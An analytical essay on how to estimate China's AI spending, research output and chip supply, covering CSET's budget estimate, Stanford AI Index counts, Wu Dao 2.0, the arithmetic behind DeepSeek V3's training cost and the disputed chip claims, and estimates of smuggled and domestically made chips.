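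Most of the money was for applied research and development. To estimate AI's share of it, Acharya and Arnold read the government's calls for proposals under its National Key R&D Programs, which listed 594 smaller projects. Under a strict test, which required an explicit reference to AI, intelligent systems or a recognised AI method, 22 projects counted as AI. Under a looser test, which also accepted words such as "smart" and "robot", 85 did. The projects that passed made up 3 percent of the funding under the strict test and 13 percent under the looser one. Acharya and Arnold lowered the upper figure to 10 percent, partly because many of the extra projects were probably paying for machinery.

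Military research was the hardest part to estimate, because China does not publish its defence R&D budget. The ministry's total for science and technology included 308.8 billion yuan that it did not assign to any purpose. To get an upper limit, Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of this money was military, which they thought highly unlikely. They then assumed that 60 percent of it paid for R&D and that 1 to 10 percent of that R&D money went to AI.

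The parts added up to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. The authors asked readers to take only the order of magnitude from these figures. They had low to moderate confidence that the government had spent "a few billion dollars", and moderate to high confidence that it was not spending tens of billions. They were more certain of the upper limit because $20 billion would have been nearly a third of all the public R&D spending China reported.

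The American government planned to spend about $5 billion on AI R&D in the 2020 fiscal year, including roughly $4 billion for defence. MIT Technology Review concluded that the United States might be outspending China on military AI. That is possible, but the conclusion relies on the part of CSET's estimate that Acharya and Arnold trusted least.

They assumed that two programmes were typical of all Chinese research, and they used calls for proposals from late 2018 and 2019 in place of records of what the government spent in 2018. These choices could easily make the estimate wrong by a factor of two. But even the top of the range would have to be too low by a factor of eight for spending to have reached $70 billion.

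Acharya and Arnold also examined guidance funds, in which a Chinese government body puts up some money and asks private investors and state companies for the rest. The 48 funds that might invest in AI had announced targets totaling $628 billion. But China's guidance funds as a whole had raised at most a third of their targets, which would leave these 48 with about $209 billion. If they had invested a fifth of that in 2018, with 5 to 20 percent going to AI, their AI investment that year would have been $2 billion to $8 billion. This money buys shares in companies, so only part of it pays for research. Shanghai's AI fund opened in August 2019 with a tenth of its $15 billion target.

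CSET's estimate was for 2018, five years before Wang testified, so it could not show what China's government was spending by then. But anyone who had read it would have known to ask whether $14.75 billion was a government budget or a market forecast.

### Private money in 2025

In 2025, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) took these figures from Stanford University's annual AI survey. They cover money that investors put into companies and leave out what companies such as Alibaba and Google spend from their own revenue. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* adds that China's guidance funds complicate the comparison.

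CSET's upper limits for Chinese public AI spending in 2018 total about $16 billion for research and guidance funds. Even if that spending had since grown tenfold, China's public and private total would be about $176 billion, still far below American private investment alone.

Yet the same Stanford survey found that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on Arena, a site where people compare different models' answers. By that measure, much higher American spending had not produced a large lead in model quality.

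### Papers, citations and patents

The argument from publications also depends on the choice of count. Xinhua's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), an article by China's state news agency, accurately reported several of Stanford's counts. Other counts in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the United States ahead:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
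| Share of citations of AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of citations of AI patents, 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |

In a raw count of papers, a country gets one point for every paper with at least one author who works there. A routine paper counts as much as one that changes the field. By this measure China produces more than twice as many papers as the United States.

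Analysts can account for influence by counting how often later papers cite a country's work. China still leads on this measure, but by a smaller margin than in number of papers. The United States leads among the 100 most-cited papers, but its lead has shrunk quickly since 2021, when it had 64 of them and China had 33. If the counts shift as much in the next year as they did in the last, China would take the lead.

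Stanford's researchers could not tell which country 39.3 percent of the 2024 papers came from, more than twice China's share. They think the database changed how it records authors' institutions. The American share fell by three percentage points that year, and part of the drop may be due to American papers with no recorded country. The researchers also counted only papers in English, so China's total output is probably larger than the table suggests.

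Patent citations are also biased, because inventors in every country mostly cite domestic patents. Model counts depend on which models qualify. The research group Epoch AI chooses "notable" models by hand, using criteria such as technical advances and historical importance. Wang told senators in 2023 that China had developed 130 large language models, roughly 40 percent of the world's total, but the Reuters article he cited was about an approaching shakeout among them.

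Analysts can also count papers accepted at leading AI conferences. These conferences reject most submissions, so acceptance is a sign of quality that is available before citations have built up. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reproduces The Economist's count of papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences. The United States and China lead the count. The Economist credited each paper to the country where its first author works, so a Chinese graduate at a Californian company counts for the United States. At the 2023 hearing, Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited CSET research showing that the vast majority of foreign research students, including Chinese ones, stay in the United States or elsewhere in the West. A count by nationality would therefore make China look much stronger.

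### Wu Dao 2.0

On 1 June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released a year earlier. Du (2021) wrote that the Chinese laboratory had "toppled" OpenAI in the size of model it could train, but warned that the numbers give an incomplete picture. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* called the model "seemingly capable of doing everything GPT-3 can do, and more".

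Treating size as a sign of ability had some basis, because researchers had found that language models improve fairly predictably as developers make them larger and give them more data and computing power. But size, data and computing power have to grow together, and the announcement emphasised only the number of parameters.

In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) studied 26 Chinese models by reading the developers' papers and interviewing researchers. They found that Wu Dao 2.0 was a series of separate models for language, images and other tasks. No paper clearly described the one with 1.75 trillion parameters, so outsiders could not properly judge what it could do. The Wu Dao language model that had a paper had two versions, with 11 billion and 198 billion parameters.

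How developers arrange the parameters also matters. An ordinary model uses every parameter to process each word. A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each word, so developers can add trillions of parameters without needing much more computing power. The Beijing academy had developed such a system for Wu Dao.

Alibaba's M6-10T is another Chinese model with a misleading parameter count. It had 10 trillion parameters, about 57 times as many as GPT-3, but according to the figures in Ding and Xiao, its training used less than a fiftieth as much computing power.

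Some Chinese models of the time were nevertheless good. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record in 2021 on SuperGLUE, a well-known test of English comprehension. Ding and Xiao judged that the top Chinese models were not far behind the best Western ones. An official who dismissed all Chinese work because of the hype about Wu Dao would have underestimated China's progress.

### What analysts can learn from papers

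Analysts often learn more from reading a few papers carefully than from counting thousands. Authors usually describe their equipment, for example. Only 3 of the 26 projects that Ding and Xiao studied reported training their models without Nvidia chips. This was good evidence of how much Chinese developers depended on American technology in 2022, the year the United States restricted chip sales. The papers also contained early signs of an alternative, since Huawei had trained a large model on its own processors by April 2021.

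Some authors disclosed that they lacked enough computing power. Alibaba's researchers planned to train a model called PLUG for 120 days but stopped after 35. Huawei's team also ended its training early. Such admissions are credible because companies have little reason to make themselves look weak.

Lists of authors and their institutions show who works with whom. In August 2022 Zhipu AI appeared with Tsinghua University and the Beijing academy as a developer of GLM-130B, an open bilingual model. An analyst who followed such lists could have noticed the company years before it was familiar in Washington. Papers can also include details of training costs, as DeepSeek's did in 2024, but these need careful reading.

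Publication counts are less useful when researchers have strong reasons to publish as much as possible. In April 2022 readers found more than ten plagiarised sections in the Beijing academy's 200-page survey of large AI models, which had nearly 100 authors. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had given graduate students as little as a week to write a section. The survey would still have counted as another Chinese paper, and perhaps added many citations.

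Publication also takes time. Stanford's report appeared in April 2026, but its latest data on papers were from 2024, and some of the research in those papers was done earlier still. Citations take longer to accumulate, so paper and citation counts are little help in judging how good Chinese models are this month.

### When researchers stop publishing

The most serious gap is in work that researchers don't release. Stanford HAI credits companies with 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, but developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. Companies also produced fewer of the 100 most-cited papers, down from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. An analyst who relied on these papers would think companies were leaving the field, when they were building nearly all the notable models.

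The same change may distort comparisons between countries. Companies account for about a quarter of American AI papers and 18 percent of Chinese ones, so if companies everywhere became more secretive, the number of American papers would probably fall more than the number of Chinese ones. Some of the decline in America's share of top papers could therefore reflect secrecy, though it's impossible to tell how much from the published counts.

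A fall in publication might also mean that a government has classified a subject, as the disappearance of papers on nuclear fission did in 1942. But researchers may instead have lost their funding or moved from research to building products, or they may be publishing as much as before in journals that the database does not cover.

Analysts can narrow down the explanation for a drop in papers by looking at who has stopped publishing and in which subjects. Budget cuts would probably reduce papers across many fields, and a change in a database would affect unrelated authors at the same time. It would be more suspicious if 20 specialists in one subject stopped publishing within a few months, stayed in their jobs and no longer came to conferences. Even then, the reason could be commercial secrecy, so analysts would need to find out who was paying the researchers.

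## DeepSeek's training cost, 2024-2026

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight language model called V3. Its technical report put the training cost at $5.576 million. On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further to work through problems at length before answering. By 27 January DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

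Two claims about DeepSeek spread through Washington. One was that the Chinese company had trained a frontier model for under $6 million, which some people took as proof that export controls had failed. The other was that it secretly had about 50,000 restricted American chips, so the controls needed tightening. Both claims could be true, because the first is about a single training run and the second is about all the chips DeepSeek had, but many people assumed that one had to be false.

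### The claim that training was cheap

The figure changed as it spread. On 28 January, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek said R1 had cost under $6 million to train, and dated R1's release to December. Both the cost and the release date were V3's. Saleem's Wccftech article *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions* put R1's cost at about a fiftieth of what such models typically cost.

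In *AI's Emerging Paradox*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Rinehart (2025) saw R1 as a challenge to the assumption that advanced AI requires enormous computing resources, but added that DeepSeek's models still weren't cheap. Export controls depend on a version of that assumption, because they hold China back only if its developers need chips they cannot get. According to CSET's *Worth Knowing*, the view that the controls "didn't work" was a common refrain in the month after R1's release.

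DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for China after the United States restricted its best chips in October 2022. The H800 calculates as fast as the restricted H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The Commerce Department decided that it was still too powerful and restricted it in October 2023. V3 was therefore evidence that the original rules had left a gap for a year. It did not show whether the later rules would work, because DeepSeek used chips that Nvidia had been free to sell.

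Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member then at CSET, said revoking the controls would be a "huge victory" for China (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*). Nvidia, which loses sales to the controls, said DeepSeek's work fully complied with them.

### Working out the cost

Anyone could have checked the training cost in December 2024, because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains all the necessary numbers.

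| Input | Reported value | How outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | Download the model and inspect it |
| Training data | 14.8 trillion tokens | Compare it with similar models |
| Chip time for the main training run | 2.664 million H800-hours | See whether the chips could do the work in that time |
| Chip time in total | 2.788 million H800-hours | The same |
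| Price | $2 per chip-hour | Compare it with rental prices |

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). During training, predicting a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴.

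The main run's 2.664 million chip-hours come to 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The full 2.788 million hours would give 3.3 × 10¹⁴, but they include later stages of training that the 14.8 trillion tokens do not cover. An H800 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek's chips ran at roughly a third of that speed.

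DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, though, which the chip can process about twice as fast. Epoch AI compared the run with the 8-bit speed of one version of the H800, 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and found that the chips had run at 23 percent of that maximum. The figure is believable because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, especially in a mixture-of-experts model, whose parts are spread over many chips. Epoch AI considered the result unremarkable and joked that the real mystery was why the run had been so expensive.

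This test could have caught a false figure. If DeepSeek had reported a tenth as many chip-hours, each chip would have needed to run at more than twice its maximum speed. If training had taken ten times the reported hours, the chips would have run at only about 2 percent of their maximum, which would be strange given how hard the engineers worked to keep them busy. But the test is too coarse to catch smaller errors. If training had taken twice the reported hours, the chips would have run at about 11 percent, which is poor but possible.

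Epoch AI confirmed from V3's published files that the model has roughly the reported number of parameters, but only DeepSeek knows how much text it used and how long its chips ran. DeepSeek's numbers do agree with each other. At 3.7 days per trillion tokens, 2,048 chips would take about 55 days to process 14.8 trillion tokens, which matches the reported number of chip-hours. Someone inventing the figures could make them consistent too, but would also have had to choose a plausible chip speed. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting.

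At $2 an hour, 2.788 million hours cost $5.576 million. The claim is therefore plausible as the cost of one final training run.

### What the figure leaves out

The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" states that its $5.6 million figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure is also hypothetical, because it prices the run as if DeepSeek had rented the chips. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 chips, and buying such a cluster costs far more than renting it for two months.

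Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS told the House science committee that DeepSeek's training cost figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments, so members could not fairly compare it with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies were said to need. He also said it left out the fine-tuning after the main run, which is slightly wrong, because DeepSeek's total includes $10,000 for that stage.

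The research behind V3 was expensive. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, a report from the chip research company SemiAnalysis, noted that one of V3's main innovations, a way of using less memory, had taken a team several months to develop. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. The server cost is almost 300 times the cost of the final training run. Neither figure is the cost of V3, because DeepSeek also used the servers for other models and shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it.

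A fair comparison is between the costs of final training runs. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). If that means $30 million, DeepSeek spent about a fifth as much as Anthropic. DeepSeek's engineers still did very well, but readers had heard that the figure was a fiftieth.

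Part of the saving came from DeepSeek training its model later. Patel and colleagues compare V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out seven months earlier. Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing power, so any competent company could have matched GPT-4o more cheaply in December than in May.

### The 50,000 chips

The second claim came from Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, who had told Congress in 2023 that China was spending three times as much as the US government on AI. TipRanks' *Musk and Scale AI's CEO Suggest that DeepSeek Has More NVDA Chips* dates the claim to a CNBC interview on 23 January 2025. Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* quotes him as saying, "my understanding is that DeepSeek has about fifty thousand H100s." Wang gave no source and said that DeepSeek couldn't talk about the chips because having them broke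 American export controls. This explanation made the claim hard to disprove, since DeepSeek's silence now counted as evidence for it.

Wang also argued that so many chips would cost far more than the $5.58 million DeepSeek had announced. That is true, but he was comparing the price of owning a fleet of chips with the price of renting some of them for two months. In early February Wang was due to meet members of Congress and Trump administration officials to discuss the threat from Chinese AI models, according to Wenxuecity (2025), a Chinese-language news site.

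Patel and colleagues published a more detailed estimate on 31 January. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, but warned that this "is not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". Hopper includes three chips with different legal histories.

| Chip | Patel and colleagues' estimate | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | About 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
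| H100 | About 10,000 | No |
| H20 | Apparently most of the rest, some still on order | Yes, at the time of the estimate |

By this count, only about a fifth of the chips were of a type that Nvidia could never sell to China. The H20 also has only about 30 percent of the H100's maximum speed. If the remaining 30,000 chips were all H20s, the 50,000 together would have the computing power of about 29,000 H100s. Wang's version therefore overstated both DeepSeek's computing power and the scale of any lawbreaking.

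Even this estimate is hard to check. Patel and colleagues didn't explain in their article how they counted the chips, and referred readers to a detailed model that SemiAnalysis sells. CSET credited Patel with a lower figure of at least 20,000 Hopper chips, split evenly between H100s and H800s. That figure may be lower only because it leaves out the H20s. "Access" can also include chips that a company rents in another country, and American rules did not generally forbid such rentals.

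DeepSeek had never claimed to own only 2,048 chips. Fortune (2025) reported on 27 January that the company said it had access to 10,000 A100s, an older chip, obtained before the export controls. If DeepSeek did have 50,000 Hopper chips, it used about 4 percent of them for V3's final run. Companies that train AI models need far more chips than a single run uses because they also test ideas and serve customers.

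### What came out later

Officials repeated the chip claim without adding much evidence. At a confirmation hearing on 29 January 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and found ways around the controls. In April the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a report on DeepSeek that the company "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted" from export to China.

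"Reportedly" means that the committee was repeating someone else's count. "Currently" matters because the Trump administration had started requiring licences for the H20 that same month, so the total could include thousands of chips that DeepSeek had bought legally. The committee used the report to call for tighter controls and demanded that Nvidia explain its sales in Asia. The administration agreed that summer to let Nvidia sell H20s to China again.

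In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls. Nvidia replied that its review showed DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The official may have had good intelligence but gave the public no number, document or name. Both statements could be true if DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and used H100s for other work.

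In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, which put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, or about 147,000 H800 hours at $2 an hour. The original paper had omitted this figure, and Patel and colleagues had suspected that was because it would reveal how many chips DeepSeek had. Epoch AI had used details in the original paper to estimate a cost of about $1 million, which it thought was as likely to be too low as too high. That was more than three times the figure DeepSeek later reported. The largest uncertainty in the estimate was how many answers the model generated in each training step, which DeepSeek had not published.

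The reviewers could ask DeepSeek for details and check whether they made sense, but they could not inspect its computers, so the $294,000 remains the company's own figure. Some readers again mistook it for the cost of the whole model. Reproducing R1 from scratch would require training V3 first, which brings the total for the final runs to about $5.9 million.

The argument resumed in February 2026, before DeepSeek released V4, when a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that the company had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States had never allowed China to buy. The official would not say how the government knew. The arithmetic that supported V3's cost can't show which chips DeepSeek used, because a training run takes about the same number of operations on any chip. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on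 more than 32 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that is at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, almost three times as many as for V3. DeepSeek could have performed them on smuggled Blackwells, on older Nvidia chips or on a mixture that included Chinese chips.

### Why computing power is a weak guide to ability

Even an analyst who knew exactly how much compute DeepSeek had used would struggle to work out how good the model was, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling.

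Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how fast. They first put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They could compare models that had never taken the same test, because other models had taken both. They then assumed that a model's ability C depends on the number of training operations F in this way:

C = k × log F + b

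k measures how much ability a developer gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the training methods, including the data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used families of models that Meta had trained by the same method at different sizes, so that differences in ability came mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A year's rise lets a developer reach the same ability with log F lower by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77. Since these are natural logarithms, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six.

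The estimate depends heavily on which family of Meta's models supplies k:

| Model family | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

The rate could therefore be anywhere from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that better methods help small and large training runs equally, which may be wrong. Another assumption was that one number can describe a model's ability, though some models are much better at coding than at interpreting images. Even so, their central estimate is close to others. Patel and colleagues cite estimates of about fourfold a year and mention that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the rate could be tenfold.

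These rates give a rough idea of how long a lead an advantage in compute provides. Suppose a Chinese developer can use only a tenth as much compute as an American one but learns of every new method at the same time. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, the Chinese developer could match today's American model in about 15 months. It would take 20 months at a fourfold rate and only nine at a twentyfold rate, so the controls could be working exactly as intended and still leave China less than a year behind.

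Better methods also help the side with more chips. Patel and colleagues expected Western companies to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately, and they observed that AI companies tend to spend the savings on training better models. So the low cost of V3 was poor evidence that chips had stopped mattering. Chhabra was still telling senators in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor the United States could control.

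Training after the main run further weakens the link between compute and ability. R1 used about 5 percent more compute than V3 but was far better at mathematics and other reasoning problems. American models have improved in a similar way. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text at the end of its main training run. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for three OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

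Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders' estimates had usually been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the training that follows the main run. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the main training run of the Claude Opus 4 models and lowered his estimate after the disclosure. He also pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

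Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient, and outsiders can't check its figures the way they checked V3's, because it doesn't publish the size of its models or the amount of text it trains them on. But someone who believes that a frontier model takes several times more compute than it does will conclude that Chinese companies have too few chips to build one, and may suspect smuggling when they do.

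The same problem affects laws that use compute to decide which models need oversight. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models. He said the company had been recommending 10²⁵ since June. Training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the lower threshold.

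## How many AI chips China has

The number of AI chips that Chinese companies can use limits how many large models they can train and how many customers they can serve. They import some chips legally, buy others from smugglers, and use chips made in China, and many companies also rent chips in data centres abroad. No government publishes a breakdown by source, so analysts estimate the number from each source and add them up.

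In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimates how many AI chips China had acquired by about the end of 2025. He gives each estimate as a range in H100-equivalents and is 90 percent confident that the true number lies within it.

| Flow | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
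| Chinese-made chips | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Total | 1.8 million | 2.8 million | 4.8 million |

The middle total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. Zakaria says he would be shocked if his total were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

### Legal imports and the changing rules

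Zakaria is most confident about legal imports, because the main sellers, Nvidia and AMD, are public companies that report their sales to investors. Analysts can divide the revenue from a chip by its price to get the number sold. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the rules of October 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Zakaria thinks they got about 1.5 million, which implies a price of roughly $12,000 each. Estimates for the A100 are weaker, because Nvidia sold it worldwide until October 2022 and analysts have to guess how many went to China.

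Since 2025 the rules have changed so often that licences and announcements are now a poor guide to deliveries. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the first full quarter after Washington began requiring licences for them, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, which cites Nvidia's accounts. When Washington eased its restrictions in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports.

The H200 followed a similar path. It calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. In December 2025 Donald Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and within a week his AI adviser, David Sacks, said "They're rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg Government, *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). The Commerce Department started reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. By July more Chinese buyers had licences, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, *US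 licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). The first H200s arrived in August. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If we assume each chip cost $30,000, that was about 80,000 chips. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping them but did not say why, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

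An analyst who counted licences in July could have included hundreds of thousands of chips that had not arrived in China. Sales figures are better, but some of the chips that Chinese companies bought may be in data centres abroad, and an analyst could count those twice, as bought and as rented.

### Smuggled chips

Analysts estimate how many AI chips smugglers take into China by extrapolating from the cases that journalists and prosecutors uncover. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They wrote their paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

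Some of Grunewald and Fist's evidence came from news reports. In one case, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company and rented space in a local data centre, so that any Nvidia inspectors would find the chips there. Some weeks later the chips went to China. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though some listings were probably fake.

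The core of their model multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sold in a year. Epoch AI, which reused these inputs, gives ranges of 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. Roughly 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would make 120,000 chips, while the two lowest values give fewer than 8,000 and the two highest 1.8 million. The model draws values at random from ranges like these many thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation), and the spread of the results is the estimate. The simulation can't reveal whether the ranges are wrong. In October 2023 the same two researchers had thought that even a concerted effort would have only a 50% chance of smuggling more than 12,500 chips in 2024, so a year and a half of news reports raised their middle estimate about elevenfold.

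Prosecutors have since described much larger operations. The US Justice Department accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. According to the indictment, most of the servers went to China, but it explicitly places only $510 million worth there, all in April and May 2025. When the news broke, Zakaria raised his estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

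Epoch AI added up the diversion cases that prosecutors and journalists had described by the end of 2025 and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, make up almost 90 percent of that. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is suspicious, but those chips may not all have gone to China. Most of the allegations have not yet reached a verdict.

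Epoch AI then had to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that journalists and the authorities detect between 10 and 80 percent of smuggled chips, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion. This guess affects the estimate more than any of the cases do. If 200,000 of the reported chips really reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at 80 percent detection and 2 million at 10 percent. After combining the cases with a version of the vendor model, Epoch AI estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is almost 50 percent higher than Zakaria's figure, mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwells.

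Customs records are a partly independent check, because two countries record the same shipment. Someone sending restricted servers from Malaysia to China has a good reason to mislabel them on export, but the Chinese importer has less reason to lie, since selling these chips is legal in China. An analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared the two sets of records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these may be the servers in the indictments, so adding them to the reported cases could count them twice.

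Trade records also disagree for innocent reasons. Two customs offices may classify a server differently, or one may record where a product was made and the other where it was last shipped from. A discrepancy is more suspicious when it involves a product smugglers want and a route they are known to use, as this one does. But smugglers can send goods through Hong Kong or declare them as tea or toys, and a government that wanted to hide the trade could stop publishing the figures.

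Export surges are harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025 were 366 percent higher than a year earlier. Some of those machines may have gone on to China, but Malaysia was also building its own data centres.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips, and its AI chips are called Ascend. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official who oversees export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's production capacity for the year "will be at or below 200,000" chips. The article *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him. Kessler added that China was catching up quickly and that Americans should not have "a false sense of security".

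Private estimates for the same year were higher, some of them several times higher:

| Estimate | Huawei AI chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Kessler, Commerce Department | 200,000 at most |
| Huawei's plans, as reported by Bloomberg | About 300,000 of the 910C model alone |
| Epoch AI | About 800,000 |
| Nvidia, in a report to the US government | 1 million |

The Bloomberg figure follows from IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, which says Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The Wire China obtained Nvidia's report and found that Nvidia had done no new modelling and had taken its numbers from think tanks, consultants and banks.

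Estimates differ partly because some people count dies and others count finished chips. A die is a single piece of silicon, and one finished chip may contain several. Huawei's 910C has two large ones. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made two to three million dies for Huawei, which obtained them through another Chinese company in breach of American rules. Grunewald and Fist halved that number and assumed that 75 percent of the chips survive packaging, the step that joins the dies and memory. That leaves 750,000 to 1.125 million chips. The Wire China describes the same stockpile as two to three million AI chips, which makes it sound more than twice as large.

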